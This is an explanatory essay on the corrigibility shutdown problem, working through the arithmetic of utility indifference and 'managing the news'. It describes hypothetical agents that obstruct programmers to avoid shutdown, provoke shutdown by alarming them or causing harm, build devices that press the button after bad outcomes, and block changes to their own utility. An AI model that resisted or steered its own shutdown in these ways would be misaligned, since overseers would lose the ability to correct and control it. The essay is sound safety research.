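# Managing the news in the shutdown problem: agents that commit in advance to seek or resist shutdown depending on what they observe

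## The shutdown button and the payment meant to make an agent indifferent to it

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goal well. An agent can advance most goals further if it keeps running. If it ranks its options by how far they advance such a goal, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, even if nobody gave it a drive to survive.

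One family of proposals, called utility indifference, leaves the agent's goal unchanged and adds a payment that the agent collects if the button is pressed. The payment is sized so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. This removes the plain motive to fight over the button, but it has a side effect known as managing the news. By its own calculation, the agent gains by arranging to be shut down after bad news and to keep running after good news. This behaviour results from how the payment is defined.

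In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the problem mathematically. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its makers regard as a correction, and they treat shutdown as the crudest kind of correction. They used the button as a model simple enough to calculate with, and did not expect anyone to use these methods to fit literal buttons to real machines.

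### Three timesteps and two utility functions

At the first timestep, the agent takes one action, $a_1$, from a finite list. At the second, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, $o$, which shows whether they pressed it and may carry other news. At the third, the agent takes a final action, $a_2$. For example, an agent might run a factory for one day. In the morning it decides how to spend its hours, at noon it learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and in the afternoon it either keeps producing or shuts down.

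For each first action the agent has a probability for every possible observation, $p(o; a_1)$, so what it does in the morning can change the chance of a press at noon. A utility function $U$ attaches a number to each complete course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. The agent works backwards. It knows that in the afternoon it will take whichever final action scores highest given what has happened by then, which we can write as $A_2(a_1, o)$. It therefore rates each first action by its expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

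$$E[U; a_1] = \sum_{o} p(o; a_1)\, U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o))$$

and it takes the first action with the highest rating.

Two utility functions go into $U$. Normal utility, $U_N$, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want from the agent. They may have got it wrong, which is why they want a button. Shutdown utility, $U_S$, is the goal that makes shutting down the best action once they have pressed it. Soares and colleagues assume that someone can write $U_S$ down and admit that this is unrealistic, since an agent halfway through putting up a building cannot safely abandon its heavy machinery the moment a signal arrives. Given both functions, the task is to combine them into a single $U$ that meets five requirements:

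1. $U$ gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press by other means.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises $U_N$.

Later writers have shortened this list. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats a three-part version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as a leading one. It drops only the fourth requirement. Thorstad would also drop the third, because he sees no need to object if an agent whose actions would end in catastrophe encourages its own shutdown. That seems right for such an agent, but the third requirement guards against one that gets itself shut down because it benefits from shutdown,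 and that may do damage in the process. Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem, as it stands, lends much support to fears of existential catastrophe, but the model's calculations do not depend on whether he is right.

It is still unknown whether anything can meet all five requirements. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed the methods available at the time and found that none satisfied every part of the broader, informal definition of corrigibility in the 2015 paper. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims a construction that satisfies four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about new agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a certain class of decision problems if the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards over time.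 The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because Hudson's agent considers only its immediate reward.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The obvious way to join the two functions is to count $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does, with $U_S$ granting a fixed reward for shutting down. After a press, any reward that beats the score for carrying on will make the agent shut down. But in the morning, before any press, the agent is comparing a future with a press to one without, so the size of the reward strongly affects which future it prefers.

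Suppose the factory agent has three ways to spend its morning. It can work throughout, in which case the day is worth 10 by $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It can instead spend an hour obstructing the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or alarming them, which raises it to 90%. Either way, the lost hour reduces the day's value by $U_N$ to 9 if nobody presses. With a shutdown reward of 4, working has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while obstructing has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent obstructs. With a reward of 12, it alarms the programmers instead.

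| Morning's action | Shutdown reward 4 | Shutdown reward 9 | Shutdown reward 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 7.0 | **9.5** | 11.0 |
| Obstruct the programmers | **8.5** | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Alarm the programmers | 4.5 | 9.0 | **11.7** |

Soares and colleagues prove the general case in a pair of mirrored theorems. Theorem 1 concerns any action that costs some normal utility and lowers the chance of a press: there is always a threshold such that a shutdown reward below it makes the agent prefer this action to the default. Theorem 2 concerns any action that costs some normal utility and raises the chance of a press, and here the agent prefers the costly action if the reward lies above some threshold. Their proof of Theorem 1 gives the threshold explicitly:

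$$\zeta = v^- - \frac{p\,\chi}{\delta}$$

Here $v^-$ is the value of the obstructing action if nobody presses, $\chi$ is the value lost by obstructing, $p$ is the chance of no press under the default action, and $\delta$ is how much obstruction adds to that chance. For the factory agent, the threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. The corresponding threshold for alarming the programmers is 10.25.

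Some actions that fit these descriptions are benign. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a new subsystem obey shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers enough that they leave the button alone. The theorems require only one bad action that fits. An agent with too high a reward for shutdown will try to get itself shut down, but it can still be dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that if it cannot reach the button itself, it may deliberately cause harm to convince the programmers to press it.

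Hudson illustrates the same two failures with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target and must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse these requests, its best route includes a detour to a button that disables them. If the designer instead rewards the agent for complying, its best route loops back to trigger requests.

Rewards between 7.75 and 10.25 work for the factory agent only because it loses a full unit by meddling. If it lost only 0.01, the range would narrow to between 9.9775 and 10.0025. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe reward left is 10, which is what the agent can get if nobody presses the button.

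A designer who knew that number could write it in. But the designer may not know it when building the agent, and it changes afterwards. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery. Its prospects under $U_N$ now far exceed the old reward, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. After a heavy loss, the reward would be worth more to the agent than carrying on, and it would have a reason to get the button pressed. To keep the agent indifferent, the reward has to change with the agent's prospects.

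### A payment that follows the agent's prospects

Soares and colleagues object to listing forbidden moves and attaching a penalty to each, because the agent would still gain from changing the programmers' minds. It would therefore have reason to search for a method that the written definition of manipulation fails to cover. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) rejects another approach, convincing the agent that nobody will ever press the button. He argues that this proposition is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have dangerous and unpredictable effects. His own method changes what the agent values without making its beliefs false.

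That method comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which applies it to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, placed between the signal and the shutdown. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article of the same name describes Armstrong's report as the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. Soares and colleagues use a variation in which the payment depends on whether the agent observes the button being pressed.

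Their variation uses conditional expectation, the average of a quantity over only the cases that meet some condition. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5. If the roll is known to be even, the possible results are 2, 4 and 6, each with a probability of one third, so the average is 4. The die is the same in both calculations, but the second leaves out the odd rolls and scales up the probabilities of the even ones so that they add up to one.

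For the agent with the button, $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ is the normal utility it expects on average over the cases in which nobody presses, if its first action is $a_1$. The bar introduces the condition and the semicolon introduces the action. Soares and colleagues then define the combined utility as

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \text{ shows no press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \text{ shows a press} \end{cases}$$

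with

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The quantity $f(a_1)$ is the conditional payment. An agent that maximises this $U$ is an indifferent agent.

The first part of the payment is a bonus equal to the normal utility the agent could have expected had nobody pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to whatever the agent expects to receive from $U_S$, which removes its reason to seek shutdown. Suppose $U_S$ grants the factory agent 3 for shutting down. If the agent works in the morning, the payment is 10 − 3 = 7, and a press leaves it with 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. If $U_S$ granted 50 instead, the payment would be 10 − 50 = −40, and a press would still leave the agent with 10, so the arbitrary scale of $U_S$, which caused the trouble with the fixed reward, no longer matters.

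The payment also scales with the lottery, since a first action that multiplies the agent's expected normal utility also multiplies the bonus. In the three-timestep model, $f$ depends only on the first action, so what the agent observes at noon determines whether it receives the payment but not the payment's size. One payment per first action is enough in this model, but an agent that acts and observes many times would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

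Computing $f$ requires knowing what the agent will do in the afternoon, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. Soares and colleagues resolve this apparent circularity by noting that, once $a_1$ lies in the past, $f(a_1)$ is a constant. It adds the same amount to the value of every final action, so it cannot change which is best. After a press the agent picks whatever maximises $U_S$ alone, so one can work out that choice first and compute $f$ from it. This also satisfies the first requirement, because an agent that maximises $U_S$ after observing a press will shut down.

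### What the indifferent agent maximises

Theorem 4 of the 2015 paper states that the indifferent agent always prefers the first action with the higher value of $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$. The proof takes a few lines. Split the agent's expected utility into the two cases, each weighted by its probability:

$$E[U; a_1] = p(\text{no press}; a_1)\, E[U \mid \text{no press}; a_1] + p(\text{press}; a_1)\, E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

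If nobody presses, $U$ is just $U_N$, so

$$E[U \mid \text{no press}; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$$

If somebody presses, $U$ is $U_S$ plus the payment. The payment is fixed once the agent has chosen $a_1$, so it comes out of the average unchanged:

$$E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + f(a_1)$$

Now put in the definition of $f(a_1)$:

$$E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

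The two $U_S$ terms cancel and leave $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, the same value as in the other case. Since the two probabilities add up to one, averaging two equal numbers returns that number:

$$E[U; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$$

The derivation assumes that the probability of a press is strictly between zero and one after every first action, because an average over cases of probability zero is undefined. Carey and Everitt include a similar condition in their analysis of the method.

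For the factory agent, working is now worth 10, while obstructing and alarming are each worth 9. The chance of a press under each action (50%, 10% and 90% respectively) doesn't affect the ranking, and the agent will not give up even a hundredth of a unit to change it.

Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. The indifferent agent chooses its first action exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ that believes the button will not be pressed. If it then observes no press, it keeps acting like a maximiser of $U_N$.

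*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the reason with a game. A casino attendant asks a player to divide 100 dollars between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss will decide which box the player gets, but before the toss the attendant will adjust the amount in the blue box to match the red one. The player should put everything in the red box. Someone certain of getting the red box would do the same, but this player knows the toss could go either way. The red box represents the future in which the button isn't pressed, and the attendant's adjustment represents the conditional payment.

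Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief. They compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with an agent that has ordinary beliefs but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it expects to win and the second because its reward on heads is the same whether or not it bets. Armstrong had declined to plant a false belief in the agent, and the payment produces the same behaviour while leaving the agent's estimate of the chance of a press accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this comparison for events whose probability the agent cannot affect, but the agent's first action can change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed.

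The conditional payment meets the first of the five requirements, and it meets the fifth if acting as though no press will come counts as maximising $U_N$. It fails the fourth because $U_S$ no longer affects the first choice, so the agent will give up nothing to make its new subsystems obey the button. It appears to meet the second and third, since the agent will also give up nothing to change the chance of a press. But although that chance no longer serves as a weight in the first choice, the average is still taken only over cases without a press. A first action that determines which cases lead to a press therefore also determines which cases the average leaves out.

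## The coin toss and the arm that presses the button

Soares and colleagues demonstrate the consequence with a coin. The agent's single observation now includes both whether anyone has pressed the button and how a fair coin has landed. Normal utility, $U_N$, is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, whether or not the button is pressed. Before the toss, the agent can either just watch or build a tiny mechanical arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails.

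The arm has no effect on the coin, so it cannot improve the agent's prospects under $U_N$. The indifferent agent builds it anyway.

### Why watching scores 5 and the arm scores 10

The agent ranks its first actions by $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, so for each action we need the chance of heads given that nobody presses the button.

If the agent only watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin. Leaving out the cases with a press removes heads and tails in equal proportion, and half of the remaining cases are still heads:

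$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; \text{watch}] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

If the agent builds the arm, and nobody else touches the button, only two things can happen. With probability 0.5 the coin lands heads and the arm stays still. With probability 0.5 it lands tails and the arm presses. Tails without a press has probability zero, so

$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{no press}; \text{arm}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0} = 1$$

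and

$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; \text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10$$

Building the arm scores 10 and not building it scores 5, so the agent builds it. The coin still lands heads half the time, and $U_N$ still averages 5 over all the cases, but the agent now shuts down whenever the coin lands tails.

The extra 5 in the score comes entirely from the conditional payment. Suppose the shutdown utility, $U_S$, is 3 when the agent shuts down, as it was for the factory agent. The payment is then 5 − 3 = 2 if the agent watches and 10 − 3 = 7 if it builds the arm.

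| First action | Heads, no press | Tails, no press | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | never happens | 3 + 7 = 10 |

With the arm in place, the agent receives 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. After tails, it is compensated as if the press had deprived it of 10 units of normal utility, even though tails would have been worth 0 without a press too. The designer meant the compensation to replace what the agent would have had if nobody had pressed. The formula instead uses the average over the cases in which nobody presses, and those are all heads because the arm presses the button whenever the coin lands tails.

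Throughout, the agent correctly gives heads a probability of one half and expects to shut down half the time. Soares and colleagues say it nevertheless acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. They note that this resembles evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen.

### What the agent will give up for an arm

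Soares and colleagues stop at these two scores. The variants that follow are new arithmetic on their formula, not results from their paper.

Suppose first that building the arm lowers normal utility by $c$, however the coin lands. The arm then scores $10 - c$, which beats watching as long as $c$ is less than 5. The agent therefore still builds the arm when $c$ is 4.99, even though the arm does nothing for $U_N$. $U_N$ is then 5.01 on heads and −4.99 on tails, so the average $U_N$ over all the cases drops from 5 to 0.01.

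The indifferent agent gives something up for the arm because the arm ties the press to tails. This is consistent with the result that the agent gives up nothing to change the chance of a press. A device that pressed the button on the toss of a second, unrelated coin would also make the agent shut down half the time, but it would leave the average over the unpressed cases at 5, so the agent would not give up even a hundredth of a unit for it.

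The arm need not work well. Suppose it presses after tails with probability $q$ and otherwise fails. Nobody presses if the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2, or if it lands tails and the arm fails, which has probability $(1-q)/2$. The chance of heads given no press is therefore

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-q)/2} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

and the arm scores $10/(2-q)$.

| Chance that the arm works, $q$ | Score | Most the agent would pay for it |
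|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 4.09 |
| 99% | 9.90 | 4.90 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 5.00 |

Using the arm is better than only watching, as long as the arm sometimes works. How often the programmers press the button for their own reasons makes no difference, provided those reasons are unrelated to the coin. Their presses remove the same fraction of the heads cases as of the remaining tails cases, so the fraction cancels.

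### How the agent both seeks and resists shutdown

Now suppose somebody else has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. The cases without a press are then all tails, so the agent scores 0. If the agent removes the arm, it goes back to watching and scores 5. It would therefore give up as many as 5 points to remove this arm, the same number it would give up to build the other one.

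Building the arm that presses on tails breaks the third of the five requirements, since the agent has a reason to cause a press, and removing the arm that presses on heads breaks the second, since the agent has a reason to prevent one. Soares and colleagues point out that people could also play the role of the arm, because programmers who tend to press the button after what the agent counts as good news give it a reason to change that tendency.

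The paper makes a small slip when it says the agent would build an arm that presses the button "in the unlucky case that the coin comes up heads". Heads is worth 10 in this example, so the unlucky case is tails.

One formula covers both acts. Let $h$ be the chance of a press after heads and $t$ the chance of a press after tails, from whatever source. Given no press, the chance of heads is $(1-h)$ as a share of $(1-h) + (1-t)$, so the agent's score is

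$$\frac{10\,(1-h)}{(1-h)+(1-t)}$$

The score falls when $h$ rises and climbs when $t$ rises. If the two are equal, the score is 5 whatever their size.

| Press after heads | Press after tails | Press overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 5 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The agent is indifferent between the first three rows, even though the chance of shutdown ranges from almost zero to near certainty. In the second row and the last two, the chance of shutdown is one half, but the scores are 5, 10 and 0. The agent therefore has no overall preference for or against shutdown, only a preference about which results shutdown follows.

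An observer who saw only one instance of this behaviour could easily misread it. If the programmers press the button 90% of the time, whatever the coin does, and the agent can block them after heads, blocking raises its score from 5 to 10/(1 + 0.1) = 9.09. It also cuts the overall chance of shutdown from 90% to 45%, so the agent seems to be trying to survive. If the programmers press only 10% of the time and the same agent can build the arm that presses the button after tails, building it raises the score from 5 to 10 and the overall chance of shutdown from 10% to 55%. The agent now seems to be trying to get itself shut down. Raising the reward for shutdown in the first case, or lowering it in the second, would not change its behaviour, because the conditional payment cancels any constant added to $U_S$.

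### Gambles backed by shutdown

Soares and colleagues concede that this may seem innocuous with one coin and one arm. The agent did not choose the coin and only adds some unnecessary shutdowns. The damage grows once the agent can choose what to bet on. They warn that it could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes, however unlikely those are.

The following figures, which also extend the paper's example, show how extreme this can get. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 50, as measured by $U_N$, and a gamble that yields 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise yields 0. As with the coin, the gamble's result determines $U_N$ whether or not anyone presses the button. The programmers press it 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button after every loss.

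| Option | Agent's score | Average $U_N$ over all cases | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 50 | 50 | 50 | 1% |
| Gamble without an arm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Gamble with an arm | **100** | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Because the arm presses the button whenever the agent loses, the cases without a press are all wins, and the bet scores the full value of the prize whatever the odds of winning. With a perfect arm, the agent would turn down a guaranteed 99 to take the bet, even if its chance of winning were one in a million.

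A perfect arm is doing a lot of work in this example. If the arm fails after a fraction $e$ of the losses, the score becomes

$$100 \times \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999\,e}$$

At a failure rate of 1%, this is only about 9, so the agent takes the certain 50. The gamble is the better choice only if the arm misses fewer than 1 in 999 losses. Longer odds require a more reliable arm, and for a one-in-a-million prize it would have to miss fewer than about one loss in a million. With an ordinary coin, an arm that works one time in ten already beats watching. The limit is only partly reassuring, though, because an agent that stands to gain 50 has a reason to put a lot of resources into making the arm reliable.

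Arbital's article on Armstrong's method describes the same trick in a related design, where the agent gives $U_N$ a weight of 75% and $U_S$ a weight of 25%, regardless of the real chance of a press. If an asteroid were 99% likely to hit the Earth, the agent would seize the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. It would then behave as though it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing if the ticket loses, and treat the ticket as having a 75% chance of winning. The article calls a button used this way an "outcome pump". Under the conditional payment, only the cases where the button isn't pressed affect the score, so the agent would treat the ticket as certain to win.

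The agent will take some bad gambles even without an arm to press the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers an agent whose $U_N$ counts the paperclips in existence a year from now, and which can place a sealed bet on whether anyone will press its button. Nobody opens the bet until long afterwards, so it cannot affect whether the button is pressed. The agent from the 2015 paper will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely, because it ignores what it loses in the cases where the button is pressed. With the arm, the agent also chooses in which cases the button is pressed.

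That article proves that any agent indifferent in this sense must choose wrongly on some bets of this kind. The proof sets out two conditions. Under the sane pure bets condition, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the weak indifference condition, if one action is better than another both when shutdown occurs and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer the better action, even if it changes the chance of shutdown.

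To show that the two conditions conflict, the article replaces shutdown with a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to which side wins, but it can profit by betting. It sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on either side. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that whichever country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

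If the courier goes to Northland, a bet on Southland is worth 0.8 on average and a bet on Northland 0.1, so the first condition favours betting on Southland. Sending that bet to Southland instead saves the fee whoever wins, so the second condition favours sending it there. But if the courier goes to Southland, Northland will probably win, so the first condition favours switching the bet to Northland. The second condition then favours sending that bet to Northland, which again saves the fee. This returns the agent to the bet it first rejected, so its preferences are circular.

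In the coin example, the indifferent agent violates the first condition but not the second. The second condition permits the arm because neither using it nor watching is better in both the pressed and unpressed cases. Compared with watching, the arm raises the average $U_N$ from 5 to 10 in the unpressed cases and lowers it from 5 to 0 in the pressed cases. The first condition forbids giving up $U_N$ to use the arm. Suppose using the arm lowers $U_N$ by 1, while another device presses the button on the toss of an unrelated coin without lowering $U_N$. Both give a 50% chance of shutdown, and $U_N$ averages 4 with the arm and 5 with the device. The indifferent agent scores them at 9 and 5, so it chooses the arm. It can therefore refuse to give up any $U_N$ to change the chance of shutdown and still give up $U_N$ to control which result of the toss leads to shutdown.

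### Why the agent acts before the coin lands

In the three-timestep model, the agent learns from a single observation how the coin landed and whether the button was pressed. By the time it sees tails, the programmers or the arm have either pressed the button or not, and the agent's remaining action cannot change that. If it wants a press to follow tails, it has to arrange this beforehand. Setting up the arm is a precommitment, an earlier act that fixes what will happen after each possible observation.

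An agent that saw the result of the coin toss while it could still reach the button might not need to precommit, depending on when the payment takes its final value. The comparison below is derived from the definitions in the 2015 paper, which does not work through these cases. It assumes that the arm fails to press the button after 1% of tails. If the arm never failed, tails without a press would never happen, and a payment based on that case would be undefined. Armstrong gave the same warning about his original method, in which the correction divides zero by zero if the agent works out that the event is certain to occur.

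| Timing | Score without the arm | Score with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| News and press arrive together | 5 | 9.90 |
| Payment of 5 fixed first, then news, then press | 5 | 7.475 |
| News first, then a recalculated payment, then press | 5 | 5 |

The first row is the original example with a slightly unreliable arm, and its score is 10/(2 − 0.99). The other two rows assume the agent itself cannot reach the button after seeing the coin.

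Suppose the designer sets the payment before the coin toss, so that a press always leaves the agent with 5, the average of 10 and 0. The agent then sees how the coin landed. After tails, it gets 5 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise, so it has a reason to press. After heads, it gets 5 if someone presses the button and 10 otherwise, so it has a reason to prevent a press. If it can control the button at that stage, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 and doesn't need the arm. If it can't, it can expect nearly as much by using the arm.

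*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses this timing when it retells the coin example as a casino game. An attendant tosses a coin out of the player's sight and covers it with a cloth. He puts 50 dollars in a red box, and he puts 100 dollars in a blue box only if the coin landed heads. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button within five minutes, in which case the player gets the red one. Before the attendant lifts the cloth, the player has no reason to care about the button. Once the coin is visible, the player wants to press the button if the coin shows tails and to stop anyone else from pressing it if the coin shows heads.

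The guide concludes that the trouble comes from new information that changes the agent's prospects while the payment for shutdown stays the same. That is true of the casino, and it is why the lottery winner in the 2015 paper resists shutdown. It does not fully explain the arm, because the agent builds the arm before receiving any news, and building it raises the payment.

The two cases coincide if the designer's calculation accounts for the agent's later conduct. Suppose the agent will see the coin, and its attempts to press the button after tails will succeed 99% of the time. Nearly all outcomes without a press are then heads, so the conditional payment must leave the agent with 9.90 after a press instead of 5. The agent still prefers 10 to 9.90 after heads and 9.90 to 0 after tails, so it behaves as the designer predicted. Its score before the toss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 9.90, which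 is again 9.90, so the designer's more accurate forecast has increased the agent's gain from managing the news.

*A payment recalculated after the news.* The agent observes more than once, so it needs a separate payment for each partial history, as Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote. If it sees the coin before anyone can press the button, the payment depends on how the coin landed. After tails, the average normal utility without a press is 0, so the payment makes a press worth 0 too. After heads, the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Once it has seen the coin, it therefore has no reason to press the button or to protect it. Before the toss, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 with or without the arm, so it will give up no utility to build one.

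Armstrong had built something similar into the original method in 2010. He groups possible worlds that share the same history up to the chance event and sets the utility correction separately for each group, so the correction already accounts for any news the agent received before the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise compute their corrective reward from everything the agent has observed until its goal changes. In his 2010 method, Armstrong also wanted the event's probability to stay constant, so that the agent could not tie it to a coin. The shutdown button in the 2015 model lacks this protection, because what the agent builds can affect when someone or something presses it.

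The recalculation works only if it is part of the agent's utility function from the start. Suppose the agent begins with a compensating term that will bring its utility to 5 after a press, and its programmers plan to replace this term once the coin has landed. By its present utility function, the agent expects 7.5 if it keeps the old term and can control the button, but only 5 if its later self adopts the new term and leaves the button alone, so it has a reason to block the change. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning it disapproves in advance of how it will later choose. Building in the recalculation removes this conflict, though the compensating term still cancels out $U_S$.

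Even a built-in recalculation protects against the arm only if the agent sees the coin before the arm acts. Suppose the agent can choose to look away until the arm has read the coin and either pressed the button or stayed still, and then learns both results at once. No partial history before the press now contains the coin, so the payment depends on the average over heads and tails, and the score with the arm returns to 9.90. If the agent looks first, it scores 5, so it would sacrifice up to 4.90 units of normal utility to avoid seeing the coin before the arm acts.

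## Newcomb's problem and the coin compared: why causal reasoning does not prevent the behaviour

Soares and colleagues borrowed the phrase "managing the news" from a philosophical dispute about acts that are signs of things they do not cause. The philosopher David Lewis used it in a 1981 paper, reprinted in an anthology as Lewis (1988), *Causal decision theory*. Lewis was criticizing evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks acts by how good the news of having chosen them would be. He argued that in some unusual cases EDT leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which people pursue good news about things they cannot control. He preferred causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best.

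The charge of managing the news seems to fit the agent that builds the arm. The agent cannot control the coin, but it will give up normal utility for a device that makes an unpressed button a sign of heads. Causal reasoning does not prevent this, because a CDT agent with the conditional payment builds the same arm and will give up just as much normal utility for it.

### One box or two

Lewis was thinking of variations on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted the player's choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left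 that box empty if it expected the player to take both.

Under EDT, the player works out how much money to expect given each choice:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Learning that one had taken a single box would be far better news, so an EDT player takes one.

A CDT player reasons that nothing they do now can change whether the million is in the box. Let $m$ be the player's probability that it is there. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,m$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,m + 1{,}000$, so the player takes both whatever $m$ is.

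The theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) uses a predictor that is right only 51% of the time and raises the guaranteed prize to 10,000 dollars. EDT still favours one box, with an expected payoff of 510,000 dollars compared with 500,000 for taking both.

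Gallow shows exactly where the theories part by dividing the facts that matter into two groups. $K$ stands for facts that the act does not influence, such as what the predictor put in the opaque box. $C$ stands for facts that it does influence. If $u$ is the utility of the complete outcome, the value of an act $A$ is

$$\text{EDT: } \sum_K \Pr(K \mid A) \sum_C \Pr(C \mid K, A)\, u(K, C, A)$$

$$\text{CDT: } \sum_K \Pr(K) \sum_C \Pr(C \mid K, A)\, u(K, C, A)$$

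EDT and CDT differ only in the first weight. An EDT agent uses the probability of each $K$ given the act, while a CDT agent uses the probability it already had. If both boxes are transparent, the player already knows what they contain, so the act provides no further evidence about $K$ and even an EDT player takes both.

The theories can also disagree when there is no predictor. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In many versions, smoking does no harm, but smokers still get cancer more often than non-smokers. Taking up smoking can therefore be bad news about one's health without making it worse. Sjölander writes the EDT value as $E(U \mid A = a)$, the average utility among those who in fact choose $a$. The CDT value is $E(U(a))$, the average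 utility if an outside intervention set the choice to $a$.

### The same formulas applied to the coin

For the indifferent agent, the result of the coin toss belongs to $K$ and the press belongs to $C$. Whether the agent builds the arm says nothing about how the coin will land, so $\Pr(\text{heads} \mid \text{arm})$ and $\Pr(\text{heads})$ are both 0.5. The EDT and CDT formulas therefore give the same result. Shutting down is again worth 3 by $U_S$, so the payment is 7 with the arm and 2 without it. If the agent builds the arm, the value is

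$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (3 + 7) = 10$$

If the agent only watches, and the programmers press with probability $r$ for reasons unrelated to the coin, the value is

$$(1-r)(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) + r\,(3 + 2) = 5$$

A causal decision theorist would accept this calculation. The arm physically causes a press after tails, so the unpressed cases no longer include tails. This raises the conditional expectation of $U_N$ from 5 to 10 and the payment from 2 to 7. The agent only has to know how the payment depends on the arm, and need not believe that the arm influences the coin.

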